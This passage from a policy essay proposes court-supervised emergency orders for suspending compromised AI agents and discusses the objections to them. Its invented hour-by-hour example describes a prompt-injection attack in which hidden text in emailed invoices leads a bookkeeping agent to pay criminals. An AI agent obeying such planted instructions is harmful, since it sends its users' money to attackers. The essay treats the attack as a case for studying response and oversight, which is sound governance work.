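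5. **Additions.** The agency can add targets that fit the description until the total is twice the original number. Beyond that it goes back to the judge.
6. **Checks.** An expert from outside the agency examines a sample of the stops within two hours and can release anyone stopped by mistake. The operator keeps its records for the expert and the court.
7. **Notice.** Everyone who loses access gets the reason, the order's number and a telephone line with staff on it. The judge can delay the notice to suspects by up to 24 hours.
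8. **Expiry.** The order ends after 72 hours unless a judge extends it at a hearing with both sides present, for at most 14 days at a time.
9. **Log.** Within 24 hours the agency publishes the reason, the step it took and the number of targets. Details that would help an attacker follow once the fault has a fix.
10. **Payment.** The agency pays a fixed hourly sum to anyone it stopped who did not fit the description, without asking for proof of loss. Larger claims go to the court.

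These numbers are judgement calls. Seventy-two hours lets an order made on a Friday night last until the courts have been open for a full working day. A cap of twice the original number gives the agency some freedom to add targets as the service moves, as the Premier League had in London, but prevents an order for 600 stops from growing to 60,000.

It would be difficult to find someone to serve as the expert at midnight. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports on a separate House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A country with such auditors could put some of them on an on-call rota. The court should choose them, because an auditor who depends on the agency for work may hesitate to overrule it.

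### One incident, hour by hour

In this invented example, a small software firm sells 40,000 businesses a bookkeeping agent that reads and pays invoices. The agent runs on a large developer's model. One weekend, criminals begin emailing invoices with hidden text that tricks the agent into paying the criminals instead.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday 21:00 | Two banks notice agents at 14 businesses paying the same new account. They freeze the account and call the agency. |
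| 21:40 | The software firm's weekend number goes to voicemail. The model's developer answers, searches its records and finds the hidden text. |
| 22:30 | The agency applies to the duty judge. It wants the developer to close the software firm's account. |
| 23:00 | The judge refuses, because that would stop the agent at all 40,000 businesses. Instead she suspends the payment credentials of agents that have opened an invoice with hidden payment instructions since Friday. |
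| 23:30 | The banks suspend the credentials of 600 agents. The agents can still read and file invoices, and staff can still pay by hand. All 600 businesses get a message. |
| Sunday 01:30 | The expert has checked 60 of the 600 and found four that never opened such an invoice. The cause is a mistake in the developer's search, which affected 38 businesses in total. The expert releases them. |
| 03:00 | The criminals change the hidden text. The new version still fits the description, so the agency adds 90 agents without going back to the judge. |
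| 11:00 | An engineer at the software firm sees the messages and starts on a fix. |
| 23:00 | The agency publishes its log: 690 agents stopped, 38 released, 652 still suspended. |
| Monday 10:00 | The first review hearing begins, 35 hours after the order. |

The agency, the software firm, the developer, the expert and a lawyer for some of the affected businesses attend the hearing. The firm's engineer reports that 580 of the 652 suspended agents now have the fix. The agency asks to keep all 652 suspended for another 14 days, because the criminals have already changed their text once and may do so again.

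The judge asks the expert whether the fix depends on the wording. The expert has tested it on both versions and a dozen others, and it worked each time. The judge ends the suspension for the 580 immediately. She extends it for the other 72 for up to seven days, and each business gets its credentials back when it installs the fix. The 38 businesses stopped by mistake lost two hours each, so at £50 an hour the agency owes them £3,800 in total.

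The lawyer then raises the harder case of a builder that did open a poisoned invoice, but whose agent ignored the hidden text. The only person able to pay by hand was on a plane, so the staff got their wages a day late. The builder fitted the description, so it has no right to the fixed payment. The agency replies that the same suspension protected the builder from the next invoice. The judge sets a later date for that claim, which seems right, since it doesn't need to be decided by Monday.

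The order stopped 690 agents, fewer than 2% of the 40,000 that the agency first wanted to stop. It did not recover money that had left before the banks froze the account. The incident was well suited to this kind of order because the banks could see the harm and controlled the credentials. If the agents had been paying from cryptocurrency wallets, the judge might have had to choose between closing the firm's account and doing nothing.

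### Objections

Governments could use emergency orders against companies they dislike. Some people suspected this when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would remove it and whether other models had the same weakness. A template order could require those explanations. If a rival's model shares the weakness, the agency would have to apply for orders against both or tell the judge why not.

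That would make abuse harder without preventing it. Judges tend to defer to governments on national security, as the appeals court did in the Pentagon dispute. Governments can also be given powers with few limits. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the British government's October clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters wanted AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, but this doesn't show whom voters would trust to use that ability.

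Stopping a model could do more harm than the emergency. Thousands of unrelated businesses may depend on one model, whereas a car recall, one of Lieu's comparisons for a shutdown, leaves other makes of car running. The American bill expressly tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when giving an order. A hospital needs firmer protection, such as a place on a list of critical customers and a tested backup. Some services will still fail, and a judge should not agree to stop a whole model until the agency has said which ones it expects to lose.

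Competitors might try to use the order against each other. In the football cases, some internet providers had broadcasting rights to protect, and an AI company could similarly report a rival's faults just before a product launch. Letting only a public agency apply for orders removes the most direct way to do this. But AI companies have much of the expertise, so the agency will depend on them for evidence. Requiring them to disclose their interests and consulting an outside expert would help. The size limits in the American bill distort competition in another way, because a company with just under $500 million in revenue could sell a model as risky as a larger company's and be exempt.

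The British government objects that a national switch would give false security. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere.

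The power Sobel proposed would not stop a dangerous model that runs abroad, since it would close only British data centres. An order to a British bank could still work, because the bank can suspend an agent's credentials wherever the model runs. If a model runs abroad and causes harm abroad, Britain would need other countries to act. On 30 November the prime minister called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but countries that agreed on that principle would still have to decide whose court issues emergency orders out of hours.

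Finally, judges might be too slow. The Canadian hockey broadcasters waited almost eleven months for their first order, but TelevisaUnivision got one in a day, and a duty judge applying criteria that were already approved would have far less to decide. In the invented incident, the judge took half an hour and the banks took another half hour.

Waiting half an hour for a judge would allow some extra harm in a fast attack, which is why the agency can act alone if no judge is available. Officials will nearly always think that minutes count, even when, as in June, they have a whole afternoon to call a judge. An exception for every case where minutes count, though a government might reasonably want one, would therefore let them skip the judge almost every time. The judge's approval is also the only point in the first night when somebody outside the government has to agree.
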